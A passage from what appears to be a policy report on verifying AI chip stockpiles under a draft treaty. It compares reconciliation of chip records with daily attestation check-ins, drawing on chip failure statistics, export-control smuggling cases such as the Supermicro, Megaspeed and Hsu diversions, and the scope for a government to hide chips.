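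Gate checks also make slow theft risky, because the thief has to get past them every day. If the guards have only a 10% chance of noticing each day's ten chips, the chance that they have noticed at least once by day 48 is over 99%. This assumes that each day's chance is independent of the others. If the thief has found a door with no camera, or bribed the only guard on the night shift, the chance of being caught may be close to zero every day.

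### New chips and unplugged chips

Check-ins reveal the theft of new chips later than shipping records do, because a chip in a crate can't check in. Suppose the factory has registered the chips and buyers have 30 days from shipment to install them. If a crate is stolen on the first day, check-ins would raise the alarm about 34 days later, after the grace period and triage. Comparing shipping and delivery reports would reveal the theft in 15 days, or in six if receivers had to report by the next day.

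Owners also have good reasons to keep chips offline. A chip may be a spare, waiting for repair, or in a data centre that has lost power. If the verifier excuses these chips from checking in, a thief can report 1,000 chips as in storage and then take them. The verifier would find out only when someone visited the storeroom or the excuse expired.

Reconciliation handles unplugged chips better, because inspectors can count a chip whether or not it works. Under the draft treaty, chips whose use inspectors can't verify must stay switched off, and inspectors must keep checking that they are off.

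A dispersed regime could instead limit how many chips can be offline at once. Excusing 2% of the million chips in the reference case would allow 20,000 to be offline, enough to finish the forbidden run in 14 hours. If an owner could have only 100 chips offline, visiting the storeroom every 90 days would be often enough, since 100 chips would need 117 days to finish the run. However, owners could cooperate. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which splits one run between several places, may let groups of smaller sites do the work of a large one. Ten owners with 100 excused chips each would be as dangerous as one thief with 1,000, apart from some loss of efficiency. The limit would therefore have to account for all the chips offline across the country.

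### The largest theft each method catches in time

Dividing 11,700 chip-days by a method's detection delay gives the largest abrupt theft it can confirm before the run finishes. The figures below assume the worst timing for detection, because a competent thief would choose it.

| Method | Days from theft to confirmation | Largest theft confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reconciliation | 120 | About 97 chips |
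| Daily check-ins with a three-day grace period | 10.5 | About 1,100 chips |
| Cameras, seals and gates, with data reviewed daily | 3 | About 3,900 chips |

Check-ins are only just fast enough to catch the reference case, a theft of 1,000 chips. Two more days of grace, or two days of argument in the Executive Council, would let the thief finish first. Shortening the grace period to one day would raise the largest theft that check-ins can catch in time to about 1,400 chips.

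The figure for reconciliation is also optimistic because it assumes the count will reveal the missing chips. The 3,000-chip sample would probably miss a theft of 100 chips, so inspectors would need a much larger sample or have to rely on each site's own complete count.

Nothing in the table is fast enough against the theft of 10,000 chips, which could finish the run in 1.2 days. An alarm at the gate could still come in time, but confirmation would not. With 100,000 chips, the run would take less than three hours, but the thief would need far longer to move and install them, so the practical deadline is later than the calculation suggests. A government that wanted that much computing would more likely keep the chips where they were and expel the inspectors, which would be obvious without an alarm.

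All these sizes shrink tenfold if the thief continues training an existing model and the limit is 10^23 operations. Cameras would then be fast enough for thefts of up to about 390 chips, and check-ins for up to about 110. Quarterly reconciliation would be fast enough only for up to about ten, which is fewer than the 17 H100s in the smallest cluster that the draft treaty covers.

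## Which method raises fewer false alarms?

Check-ins would reveal a stolen chip within days, but they would also raise alarms about chips that had broken. Reconciliation would raise false alarms too, mostly because of paperwork errors. The comparison depends on how often chips break, how often paperwork errors occur, and how much work it takes to rule out theft in each case.

### Why honest owners set off alarms

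| What happened | Effect on check-ins | Effect on reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| A chip breaks | Silence | None while the chip stays in its rack |
| The manufacturer repairs a server | Silence until the server returns | A mismatch if different chips come back |
| A site loses power or its network | Silence from every chip there | None |
| A firmware update goes wrong | Silence from every chip with that update | None |
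| An owner puts chips in storage | Silence | None, if inspectors can count the storeroom |
| A clerk mistypes an identifier | Usually none | One chip missing and one unlisted |
| A delivery note is late | Usually none | A gap until the note arrives |
| An owner resells a chip without reporting it | A wrong location, or silence | A gap at the seller and an unlisted chip at the buyer |
| An owner retires a chip and scraps it without a certificate | Permanent silence | A permanent gap |

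Most false alarms from check-ins come from hardware, so they continue for as long as the chips run. Most errors in the records come from movements, such as deliveries and repairs, and an error stays fixed once a clerk corrects it. Both problems can occur when a repair replaces the chips. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) identifies the board that holds a server's chips as a main source of crashes. If the manufacturer swaps that board, eight identifiers may change at once.

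### How often AI chips fail

Published failure rates differ widely, mainly because engineers count different things as failures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training its Llama 3 models, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. It attributes 58.7% of them to the AI chips, which comes to about 10% per chip per year (about 11% if the individual faults in its table are added up). But a fault that interrupts training doesn't necessarily disable the chip permanently. Only three interruptions needed significant intervention by staff, and software handled the rest.

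*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips per server, that is again about 10% per chip per year, now including software bugs and other causes. The same paper gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips, or 29% per chip per year, which is nearly three times as high even though both figures come from Meta.

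Physical replacements are much rarer. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. Its staff replaced two of 608 H100s in 146 days and four of 448 older A100s in 895 days, or about 0.8% and 0.4% a year. With only two H100 replacements, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. In the same period, the H100s logged 1,821 critical errors, about 900 for each chip replaced.

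Whole servers fail too. In IBM's cluster, about 2% crashed each month, and 5% in the worst month. Most of the serious failures needed a repair by the manufacturer. New models may be even less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research paper, describes a cluster of more than 1,600 accelerators of a new type, which at first had 5.52 disruptions a day, or more than one per accelerator per year.

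None of these studies reports how many chips stay silent for longer than the grace period, which is the number a verifier would care about. It should be higher than the replacement rate but, because most interruptions are short, lower than the interruption rate. An assumed rate of 5% a year falls between the two.

### Counting silent chips

At a 5% annual failure rate, an average of about 137 of the million chips in the reference case would stop checking in each day without any theft. If chips fail independently, the standard deviation of that daily count is about 12, the square root of the average. A thief who took 1,000 chips at once would raise the day's count to about 1,137, which is 85 standard deviations above normal and too high to be explained by chance.

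A thief who took 10 chips a day would raise the daily total of failures to 147, less than one standard deviation above normal and too small to notice on any one day. But over 100 days, the verifier would expect about 13,700 failures with a standard deviation of 117, so the 1,000 stolen chips would put the total 8.5 standard deviations above normal.

This calculation assumes the verifier knows the failure rate exactly. If the true rate could be 10% higher or lower than the estimate (5.5% or 4.5% a year instead of 5%), the expected number of failures is uncertain by about 1,370, and the number of stolen chips is well within that range. The same calculation with measured rates gives the following results.

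| Rate used | Silent chips a day without theft | Size of the 100-day theft, rate known exactly | Size of the theft, rate uncertain by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced H100s, Cui and colleagues (0.8% a year) | 23 | 21 standard deviations | 4.3 |
| Assumed rate (5%) | 137 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Chip faults, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (10%) | 278 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Server crashes, *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (24%) | 660 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

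The last row also allows for a crash stopping eight chips from checking in at once, which makes the daily total vary more. Even at the assumed rate of 5%, if every failure took out a whole server, the theft would stand out by 3 standard deviations instead of 8.5.

To detect the slow theft at three standard deviations, the verifier would need to know the 5% rate to within about 2.3% of its value. That seems possible, because a register of a million chips would have about 50,000 failures in one year, and chance alone would then leave an error of less than 0.5% of the rate.

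The normal failure rate changes over time. Salpekar and colleagues report that faulty computing circuits used to be the main cause of interruptions but now account for only 7%, while memory faults have risen to 23%. A new chip model or a hot summer could change the failure rate by more than the theft does. If the theft began on the first day of the regime, the verifier's baseline would already include the stolen chips.

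### Asking to see the dead chips

If owners must account for each silent chip individually, the verifier doesn't need to estimate the failure rate. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and that rule could apply in a dispersed regime too. After 100 days of slow theft, the register would list about 14,700 silent chips. Honest owners could produce the 13,700 broken ones or show that they had repaired them, but the thief could not produce the other 1,000.

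The verifier no longer needs to judge whether 13,700 is a normal number of failures, because it knows which owner must account for each missing chip. If owners have 30 days to present a chip that stops checking in, the first ten stolen chips would become overdue about a month after the theft began, and ten more would become overdue each day after that.

Some honest owners would still fail to produce a dead chip because a technician had thrown it away. If that happened to 1% of dead chips, it would add one or two overdue chips a day. The thief's ten a day would therefore be easy to see, even if the verifier's estimate of that rate were wrong by a factor of two or three.

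Inspectors could detect the theft by checking a small sample of the silent chips. The stolen chips make up about 7% of the 14,700, so if inspectors asked to see 43 at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one stolen chip. Without check-ins to show which chips they can ignore, inspectors would have to sample from the whole register, and detecting the same theft would take 3,000 checks.

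One missing chip in a sample of 43 would be weak evidence of theft, because careless disposal alone gives a 35% chance of finding at least one. A sample of 440 would distinguish theft from carelessness, since inspectors would expect about four missing chips if owners were merely careless and about 34 if someone had stolen 1,000 chips.

### Patterns of silence

The register also shows which silent chips share a server, a site, an owner or a firmware version. An outage usually affects everything that depends on the same cable or power supply. If all 25,000 chips at a site fall silent in the same second and return six hours later, the likely cause is a power cut. If chips with the same new firmware fall silent at hundreds of companies, the update is probably faulty. If all million chips fall silent, the fault may be in the verifier's own server.

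Theft, by contrast, affects chips that share an owner. Suppose a data centre rents space to several companies, and one company's chips stop checking in while the other companies' chips on the same network continue. A building outage wouldn't cause that, although a mistake by the company's own administrator might.

Grouping the chips also helps detect slow theft. A site with 25,000 chips should have about 342 failures in 100 days at the assumed rate. If a thief took all 1,000 chips from that site, it would have about 1,342 apparent failures, nearly four times as many. A 10% error in the failure rate couldn't explain the difference, and the verifier could compare the site with others that use the same model. But if the thief took 25 chips from each of 40 sites, the extra losses at each site would be only 1.4 standard deviations. Grouping therefore helps catch a single dishonest owner, but not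 someone who can steal a few chips from every site.

A thief could also cut the power to a site as cover for removing 1,000 chips. The verifier should therefore compare the lists of chips that answered before and after the outage, rather than closing the case when most of them answer again. Some chips fail when the power comes back, so the owner would have to produce any that no longer answer.

A failing chip may show signs of trouble before it goes silent. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, trained software to predict chip failures at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, from readings such as temperature, power use and memory errors. When the software caught a fault, the warning typically came 17 to 36 hours before the repair request. A verifier that received such readings could first investigate chips that fell silent with no sign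 of trouble. But a healthy record wouldn't prove theft, because the prediction software missed 20% to 67% of faults, depending on the type. A healthy chip can also fall silent because of problems elsewhere. Software faults made up 46% of the cluster's repair requests, and power, cooling and other facility problems another 13%.

### How long to wait

A grace period screens out short interruptions, and ByteDance's prediction software similarly issues a warning only when several recent readings look bad. In tests on one type of memory fault, this rule raised the share of warnings that were correct from 29% to 61%, but lowered the share of faults caught from 69% to 42%. IBM's engineers found they could eliminate false alarms about slow connections inside their servers by averaging hourly readings over 12 hours.

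ByteDance chose to miss more faults to get fewer false alarms, because it takes staff time to move work off the chip and test it after each alert. Sun and colleagues report that 80% of alerts were correct in everyday use. A verifier should probably accept a lower percentage, because a missed theft could lead to a forbidden training run, which is worse than the interrupted job that may follow a missed fault.

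The right grace period depends on how quickly owners repair their servers. At Microsoft's cluster of new accelerators, the time to return a faulty server to use fell from 116 hours to 12 after engineers automated the process. The table applies both repair times to the reference case, using Meta's measured rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. A million chips would fill 125,000 servers, so about 288 servers would stop each day. The calculation assumes that each interruption stops the whole server from checking in, and that repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which most repairs are quick and a few take much longer.

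| Grace period | Alarms a day, 12-hour average repair | Alarms a day, 116-hour average repair | Largest theft confirmed before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 170 servers | 270 servers | About 1,500 chips |
| 1 day | 38 | 230 | About 1,400 |
| 3 days | Fewer than 1 | 155 | About 1,100 |
| 7 days | Almost none | 68 | About 800 |

If repairs are quick, a three-day grace period removes nearly all these alarms and is still just short enough to catch the theft of 1,000 chips. If repairs are slow, a week-long grace period still leaves 68 servers a day to investigate, and the thief would finish the run before anyone could confirm the theft. A regulator could therefore gain more by requiring owners to keep spare parts for quick repairs than by lengthening the grace period.

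Real repairs probably have more long delays than this calculation allows for. On Delta, servers with H100s were back in use after 2.2 hours on average, but one memory error took 19 hours to clear, and a server waiting for a part from the manufacturer could be away for weeks. No grace period helps with chips that never come back, and at Delta's replacement rate, about 23 of the million chips would fail permanently each day.

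### What share of alarms would be real

Even an accurate method produces mostly false alarms if theft is rare. At the assumed failure rate, check-ins would flag 50,000 broken chips a year. If thieves stole 1,000 chips in one theft every year, about 2% of the flagged chips would be stolen. If such a theft happened once a decade, the average would be 0.2%.

The equivalent number for reconciliation depends on how often clerks make mistakes. There is no international chip register to measure, so any error rate has to be assumed. In the invented year used for the chip balance, 140,000 new chips arrived. If owners also sent 50,000 failed chips for repair or replacement, clerks would record about 190,000 movements. If they got 1% wrong, and every mistake made a chip look missing, inspectors would find about 475 apparently missing chips each quarter. If one delivery in ten also had paperwork a week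 late, about 270 more new chips would seem to be missing on the day of the count.

Reconciliation would produce about 745 false leads per quarter, compared with about 12,500 from broken chips under check-ins. It would produce as many as check-ins only if clerks got about a quarter of all entries wrong.

| Method and assumption | Share of flagged chips stolen, one theft a year | Share stolen, one theft a decade |
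|---|---|---|
| Check-ins, 5% of chips fail a year | 2% | 0.2% |
| Check-ins, 0.8% fail a year | 11% | 1.2% |
| Quarterly reconciliation, 1% of entries wrong | 25% | 3% |

Reconciliation does better in each column, though its advantage over check-ins would be small if the only chips that stopped checking in were those that had died for good. That advantage also depends on a complete count, because the 3,000-chip sample would flag very few chips of either kind. The comparison treats every stolen chip as a separate alarm, but in practice the verifier would treat 1,000 chips that vanish from one owner on the same day as a single case and put it at the top of the list.

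The verifier's alarm on the daily total would be more reliable than the alarms on individual chips. Nuclear inspectors typically set their threshold at two to three standard deviations, according to *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* (Burr, Bonner and colleagues). If they test one balance a year, a threshold of two standard deviations gives a false alarm about once in 44 years. If they test every day, it gives about eight a year. At three standard deviations, a daily test still gives one about every two years, so if a large theft happened once a decade, about one alarm in six would be real. The verifier could set a much higher threshold for the daily chip total. At ten standard deviations, chance would essentially never cause an alarm, but the theft of 1,000 chips at once would still easily exceed the threshold. Outages would then cause most of the false alarms.

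### The work behind each alarm

In the consolidated regime, each site would have about one false lead every five days (745 a quarter across 40 sites). An inspector who already works there, as Scher and colleagues propose, could trace most of them by reading each chip's identifier and checking delivery notes, probably within hours. Inspectors would also have to certify dead chips. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks per inspector a year, 50,000 failures would take 50 inspectors, slightly more than one per site.

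In a dispersed regime, thousands of owners would hold the same 50,000 dead chips. Inspecting each chip on a separate visit would cost $500 million a year at the invented price of $10,000 a visit. Inspectors could save most of that by visiting each of 10,000 owners once a year and certifying all their dead chips, but months could then pass before an inspector visited a thief. Owners could instead post dead chips to an inspection centre, which would be cheap, and a thief would have nothing genuine to send.

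Random visits would be cheaper still. If inspectors visited the owners of a random 3% of the chips that had not checked in by the end of the grace period, they would make about four visits a day, or 1,500 a year, for $15 million. If a thief took 10 chips a day, there would be a 95% chance that the inspectors had picked at least one of the first 100. Allowing for the grace period and travel, they would find a chip missing about two weeks after the theft began, when the thief had done less than a tenth of the computing for the forbidden run.

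Inspectors would also find that honest owners had mislaid a few dead chips. If owners lost 1% of their dead chips, visits would turn up an innocent gap about every 24 days, while the thief's chips would cause one about every three days. Two or three gaps within two weeks would justify a full investigation.

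## What do chip smuggling cases show about each method?

The enforcement of American export controls comes closest to a field test of either method. Smugglers have tried to hide thousands of chips from officials. Sellers and officials have compared sales records with what auditors saw in warehouses, which is a crude form of reconciliation, but no chip had to check in. The cases give an idea of how long real diversions went unnoticed, and their dates make it possible to estimate when a stricter version of each method would have raised an alarm. The evidence ranges from guilty pleas to allegations untested in court.

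### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker, with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. It claimed to be their final user but allegedly sent many of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

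Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the $2.5 billion into roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, the servers diverted in those three weeks contained about 29,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about ten hours.

One of the three defendants, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third defendant was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive wrote that the scheme had deceived the company's compliance team (Liang,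 2026, *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*). Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that there was a scheme, but the charges against the other two are still allegations.

Supermicro's compliance team held back shipments and began audits as the customer's orders grew, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. The defendants allegedly got the holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases for data centre space. Supermicro's auditors visited in August 2025 and Commerce Department officials in December 2025, and both groups were allegedly shown non-working replicas instead of the real servers.

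The December inspection came one to two years after the first sales, which took place in 2024. Officials were probably suspicious earlier, because the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the customer long before the indictment, according to Epoch AI.

### Why a label is weak evidence

A register alone would have shown nothing wrong. The manufacturer recorded the shipments and the customer accepted delivery, so the register would have listed the chips at their declared address and the unaccounted balance would have stayed at zero until the next count. Quarterly updates to the register wouldn't have helped, because the front company would have written them.

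The result of the count then depends on whether inspectors read the labels or the chips themselves. Anyone can move a printed serial number to a replica, but not an identifier burned into the silicon. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, inspectors who read only the labels would find none of them, while inspectors who picked ten servers at random and read the chips inside would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one.

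Inspectors could also borrow from attestation by plugging in a few servers and sending each chip a random number to sign, which a non-working replica can't do. This takes longer than reading labels, but ten servers would be enough where replicas are common. The inspectors would have had to choose the servers themselves, because one defendant allegedly managed the auditors' access.

Mandatory check-ins would have given an earlier warning, about 34 days after the first diverted shipment if buyers had 30 days to install their chips. The front company could have replied that the servers were in storage, and a warehouse full of boxes would have supported that claim. A limit on how many chips one owner may keep offline would have dealt with this excuse, because a single large order would have exceeded the limit.

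Even an alarm after 34 days comes far too late to stop a ten-hour training run, but it can prevent later shipments. If the $2.5 billion in sales had been spread evenly over two years, about $116 million of servers would have left the factory in the first 34 days and about $410 million in 120 days, the worst case for quarterly reconciliation. The real amounts were probably smaller because the scheme grew over time. Either method could therefore have prevented more than four-fifths of the sales if the seller had stopped shipping as soon as the alarm was raised.

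Prosecutors say the customer lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying, another warning sign unrelated to either method. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of about 1 megawatt per thousand chips, the servers diverted in those three weeks would have needed about 29 megawatts, though newer chips need less power for the same computing. An official could have asked for the customer's electricity contract before any servers shipped.

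### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks at its sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference of about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, is an example of an unaccounted balance.

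The difference doesn't prove smuggling, because some chips might have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia hadn't visited, and part of it could come from converting rack counts into chip counts. Epoch AI gives the Megaspeed case less weight than the Supermicro indictment, and its model allows for none of the missing chips having reached China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China, but this is also suggestive rather than conclusive.

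A chip-by-chip register would have made the question much easier to settle. Inspectors could have asked Megaspeed to produce a random sample of seven registered chips. With 37% of the chips missing, the sample would have had a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If inspectors had counted every quarter from Megaspeed's founding in 2023, they could have asked about the first few hundred missing chips instead of waiting for the gap to reach 50,000.

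Check-ins would have distinguished chips at an unvisited site from chips somewhere else, because those at the site would have sent messages from the right place and the others would have been silent or too far away. Chips in storage would still have needed a visit.

### A network exposed by a warehouse visit

In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it had shut down a smuggling network in the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company had pleaded guilty to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China. Two other men charged in connection with the network had not been convicted when the department made the announcement.

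Investigators found the goods through a tip and undercover work rather than records. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), by a Commerce Department agent, describes how a representative of a logistics company told agents on 10 May 2025 about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later an undercover agent watched workers cover Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand. The agents returned the next day and removed more than $30 million worth of chips and other equipment. By then Hsu's scheme had run for about seven months, and the wider conspiracy, which allegedly began in November 2023, for about 18 months.

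Some of the evidence had been in a government database for two months. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), which charges one of the other two men, states that a New York shipping company had been filing export forms since 12 March for goods described as "adapter" parts that needed no licence. A customs officer who saw only the forms would have had no reason to object. If the officer could have compared them with Nvidia's sales records, a buyer with hundreds of H200s and no data centre might have stood out.

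The agents also found an invoice in New Jersey for 100 H200s that named Australia as the final destination. About 15 days after these chips left the seller, a register with expected arrival dates would have listed them as unaccounted for, unless the buyer had falsely confirmed delivery. In that case, the next count in Australia would have shown that they were missing.

Check-ins would have raised an alarm after about 34 days, but only if the rule covered chips sold inside the United States. Hsu's network bought some of its chips in the name of American customers, so a rule that covered only declared exports, like the one in the Chip Security Act, might have applied too late.

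Sellers stopped another alleged scheme before any chips moved. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* concerns three people accused of trying to send chips to China through Thailand. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, and that a company's compliance checks stopped the deal. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed. Screening customers is cheaper than searching for chips afterwards, but it depends on sellers being willing to refuse sales.

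### TSMC's dies and Huawei

Huawei's case began further up the supply chain. American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order appeared to match the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In 2025 CSIS, citing government sources, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies.

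TSMC's production records could have been accurate and still not have revealed the diversion, because they would have listed the dies as sold to Sophgo. To notice it, inspectors would have had to follow the dies into packaging and ask where the finished chips were. Sophgo would then have had to show them up to two million chips or explain why it had none.

Attestation check-ins would not have helped here, because a die has no working firmware until a company packages it and builds it into a product. That company also decides which keys the chip carries, so the verifier would have had no key on file.

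### When each alarm would have come

The table compares what happened with what the two methods could have done if inspectors had read chip identities from the silicon and each method had covered the chips from the day they left the factory. The times for reconciliation are worst cases.

| Case | Actual delay before discovery | Signal from reconciliation | Signal from check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
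| Supermicro servers, about $2.5 billion | One to two years from the first sales to the federal inspection | None at delivery, then a gap at the next count, within 120 days | Missed first check-in, after about 34 days |
| Megaspeed, about 50,000 chips, unproven | Unknown, but less than three years | A gap at the next count, within 120 days | Silence or a wrong location, after about 34 days |
| Hsu's network, at least $160 million | About seven months | A missing receipt after 15 days, or a gap at the next count | Missed first check-in, after about 34 days |
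| TSMC dies in Huawei processors | Unclear | Dies with no matching finished chips, if inspectors follow them into packaging | None |

Both methods look much faster than the actual investigations, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the investigators, who needed evidence that would stand up in court and may have waited to identify more of the people involved. The estimates also assume that someone acts on each alarm. Supermicro's compliance team raised an alarm, but the defendants allegedly found a way around it.

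### Trackers in the boxes

In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they considered likely to be diverted to China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers.

A tracker works while the chip is switched off in a crate and can't check in. But its battery eventually runs out, and a tracker in the packaging locates only the packaging. The smugglers in both the Supermicro case and Hsu's network repacked the goods before export, so trackers in the original boxes would have revealed the warehouse where they did this but perhaps not the final destination. Knowing the warehouse could still be useful, since a warehouse led investigators to the New Jersey pallets.

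Trackers would be more useful if officials placed them in randomly chosen servers as well as in suspicious shipments. The 1,000 chips in the reference case would fill 125 servers. If 2% of all new servers contained a hidden tracker, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the 125 did. Honest buyers would probably object to hidden devices in their data centres, and a rival government certainly would, so an international agreement would more likely use trackers that both sides had inspected.

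### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so analysts have estimated the number from known cases and from the market in China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their estimate into 2025. Epoch AI combined a similar market model with a list of known diversions. Epoch AI's report includes all three estimates.

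| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty, estimates 100,000 to 1 million H100s. The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about the number of vendors and their sales.

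Epoch AI's list of diversions is the more independent part. The alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of that. To estimate the total smuggled, Epoch AI discounts the allegations for exaggeration, then scales them up using an assumed detection rate with a median of 25%. It bases this rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it gives the upper end of the plausible range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. If the known cases were all genuine, the total would be about 375,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at 10%.

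The model's resale estimate has a median of about 700,000, compared with about 530,000 for its diversion estimate. The resale estimate relies on journalists' counts of vendors and on Epoch AI's assumption that each vendor sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight because indictments often include specific quantities.

Nvidia has played down the problem. In December 2025 it called reports of such schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. After the Supermicro charges, it told Gerut that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems. The lack of support probably makes it harder to run a very large cluster, but it evidently hasn't removed the demand, since Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

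In September 2026, C4ADS found much smaller sales. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the problem because they cover only chips named explicitly in public documents.

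An agreement that exempts small clusters could miss small shipments. The average shipment that C4ADS traced was worth $268,000, or about nine H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give, so a typical shipment may have been a single eight-chip server. The draft treaty would let an owner keep that many chips outside declared sites, where quarterly reconciliation would not count them. Check-ins could cover such a server if the rules required them.

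### The cases nobody has found

The known delays are probably shorter than the typical one, because the record includes a scheme that investigators uncovered after seven months but not one that began in the same month and is still running. David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in white-collar cases, told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop, so charges from current ones may not appear for several years. Large schemes and careless smugglers are also overrepresented, so the record can't be used to work out how often a patient smuggler with a few servers avoids detection.

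The smugglers were also private companies and individuals, working against governments that could question witnesses, search customs databases and send undercover agents into warehouses. They needed suppliers and customers, any of whom could inform on them. Epoch AI could estimate the resale market only because vendors advertised to find buyers. A government that diverted chips for its own use would have no reason to advertise, and it would employ the investigators who might otherwise expose the diversion, like the agents who visited the New Jersey warehouse.

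## Can a government that wants to cheat defeat either method?

A government hiding chips can tell data centre owners what to write in their inventories, prosecute anyone who talks to foreign inspectors and, if it has a chip factory, decide what the factory reports. Scher and Thiergart design their verification methods with such governments in mind, and suggest imagining the United States and China checking each other.

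### Who vouches for the records

Reconciliation works against a government only if someone outside its control keeps some of the records. The government can falsify more of them when more of the supply chain is on its territory.

| What the government controls | Records it could falsify | Records beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their owners | Site inventories, delivery receipts | Sales records of foreign chip designers and server makers |
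| Server makers and distributors as well | Sales and shipping records, lists of serial numbers | The foreign factory's list of chips, deliveries of foreign memory |
| The whole supply chain | Nearly everything back to the wafer | Foreign sales of chipmaking machines, other governments' intelligence |

No government is in the last row for the most advanced chips. TSMC fabricates almost all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten list only three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States) and only one maker of the most advanced lithography machines (ASML in the Netherlands). If China hid 1,000 imported H100s and removed them from its own inventories, the American seller's records would still show the delivery, and inspectors would ask where the chips were.

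Whether a record counts as independent depends on who is checking it. If the United States were the suspect, Chinese inspectors would have to rely on books kept by Nvidia, an American company, and by TSMC, whose home government depends on American arms. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the agreement without signing it. Taiwan already does this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, admitting IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that also involves the United States. China would probably want its own experts in the factory before trusting the result.

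Under the draft treaty, the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered. Each government would also run its own verification effort using its intelligence services, so neither would have to trust the other or the technical body. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified programme will have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point, so inspectors could check a sample of past sales. This check is less likely to work if the government owns the chip factory.

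### Hiding chips in the factory's scrap

A government with its own factory can report some working dies as faulty and finish them elsewhere, so it doesn't need to remove chips from a declared site. In the invented year used for the chip balance, the factory made 200,000 dies and reported 60,000 as faulty. Suppose the share of faulty dies normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of two percentage points, which is also an invented figure. That equals 4,000 dies, so hiding 1,000 would raise the number reported as faulty by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

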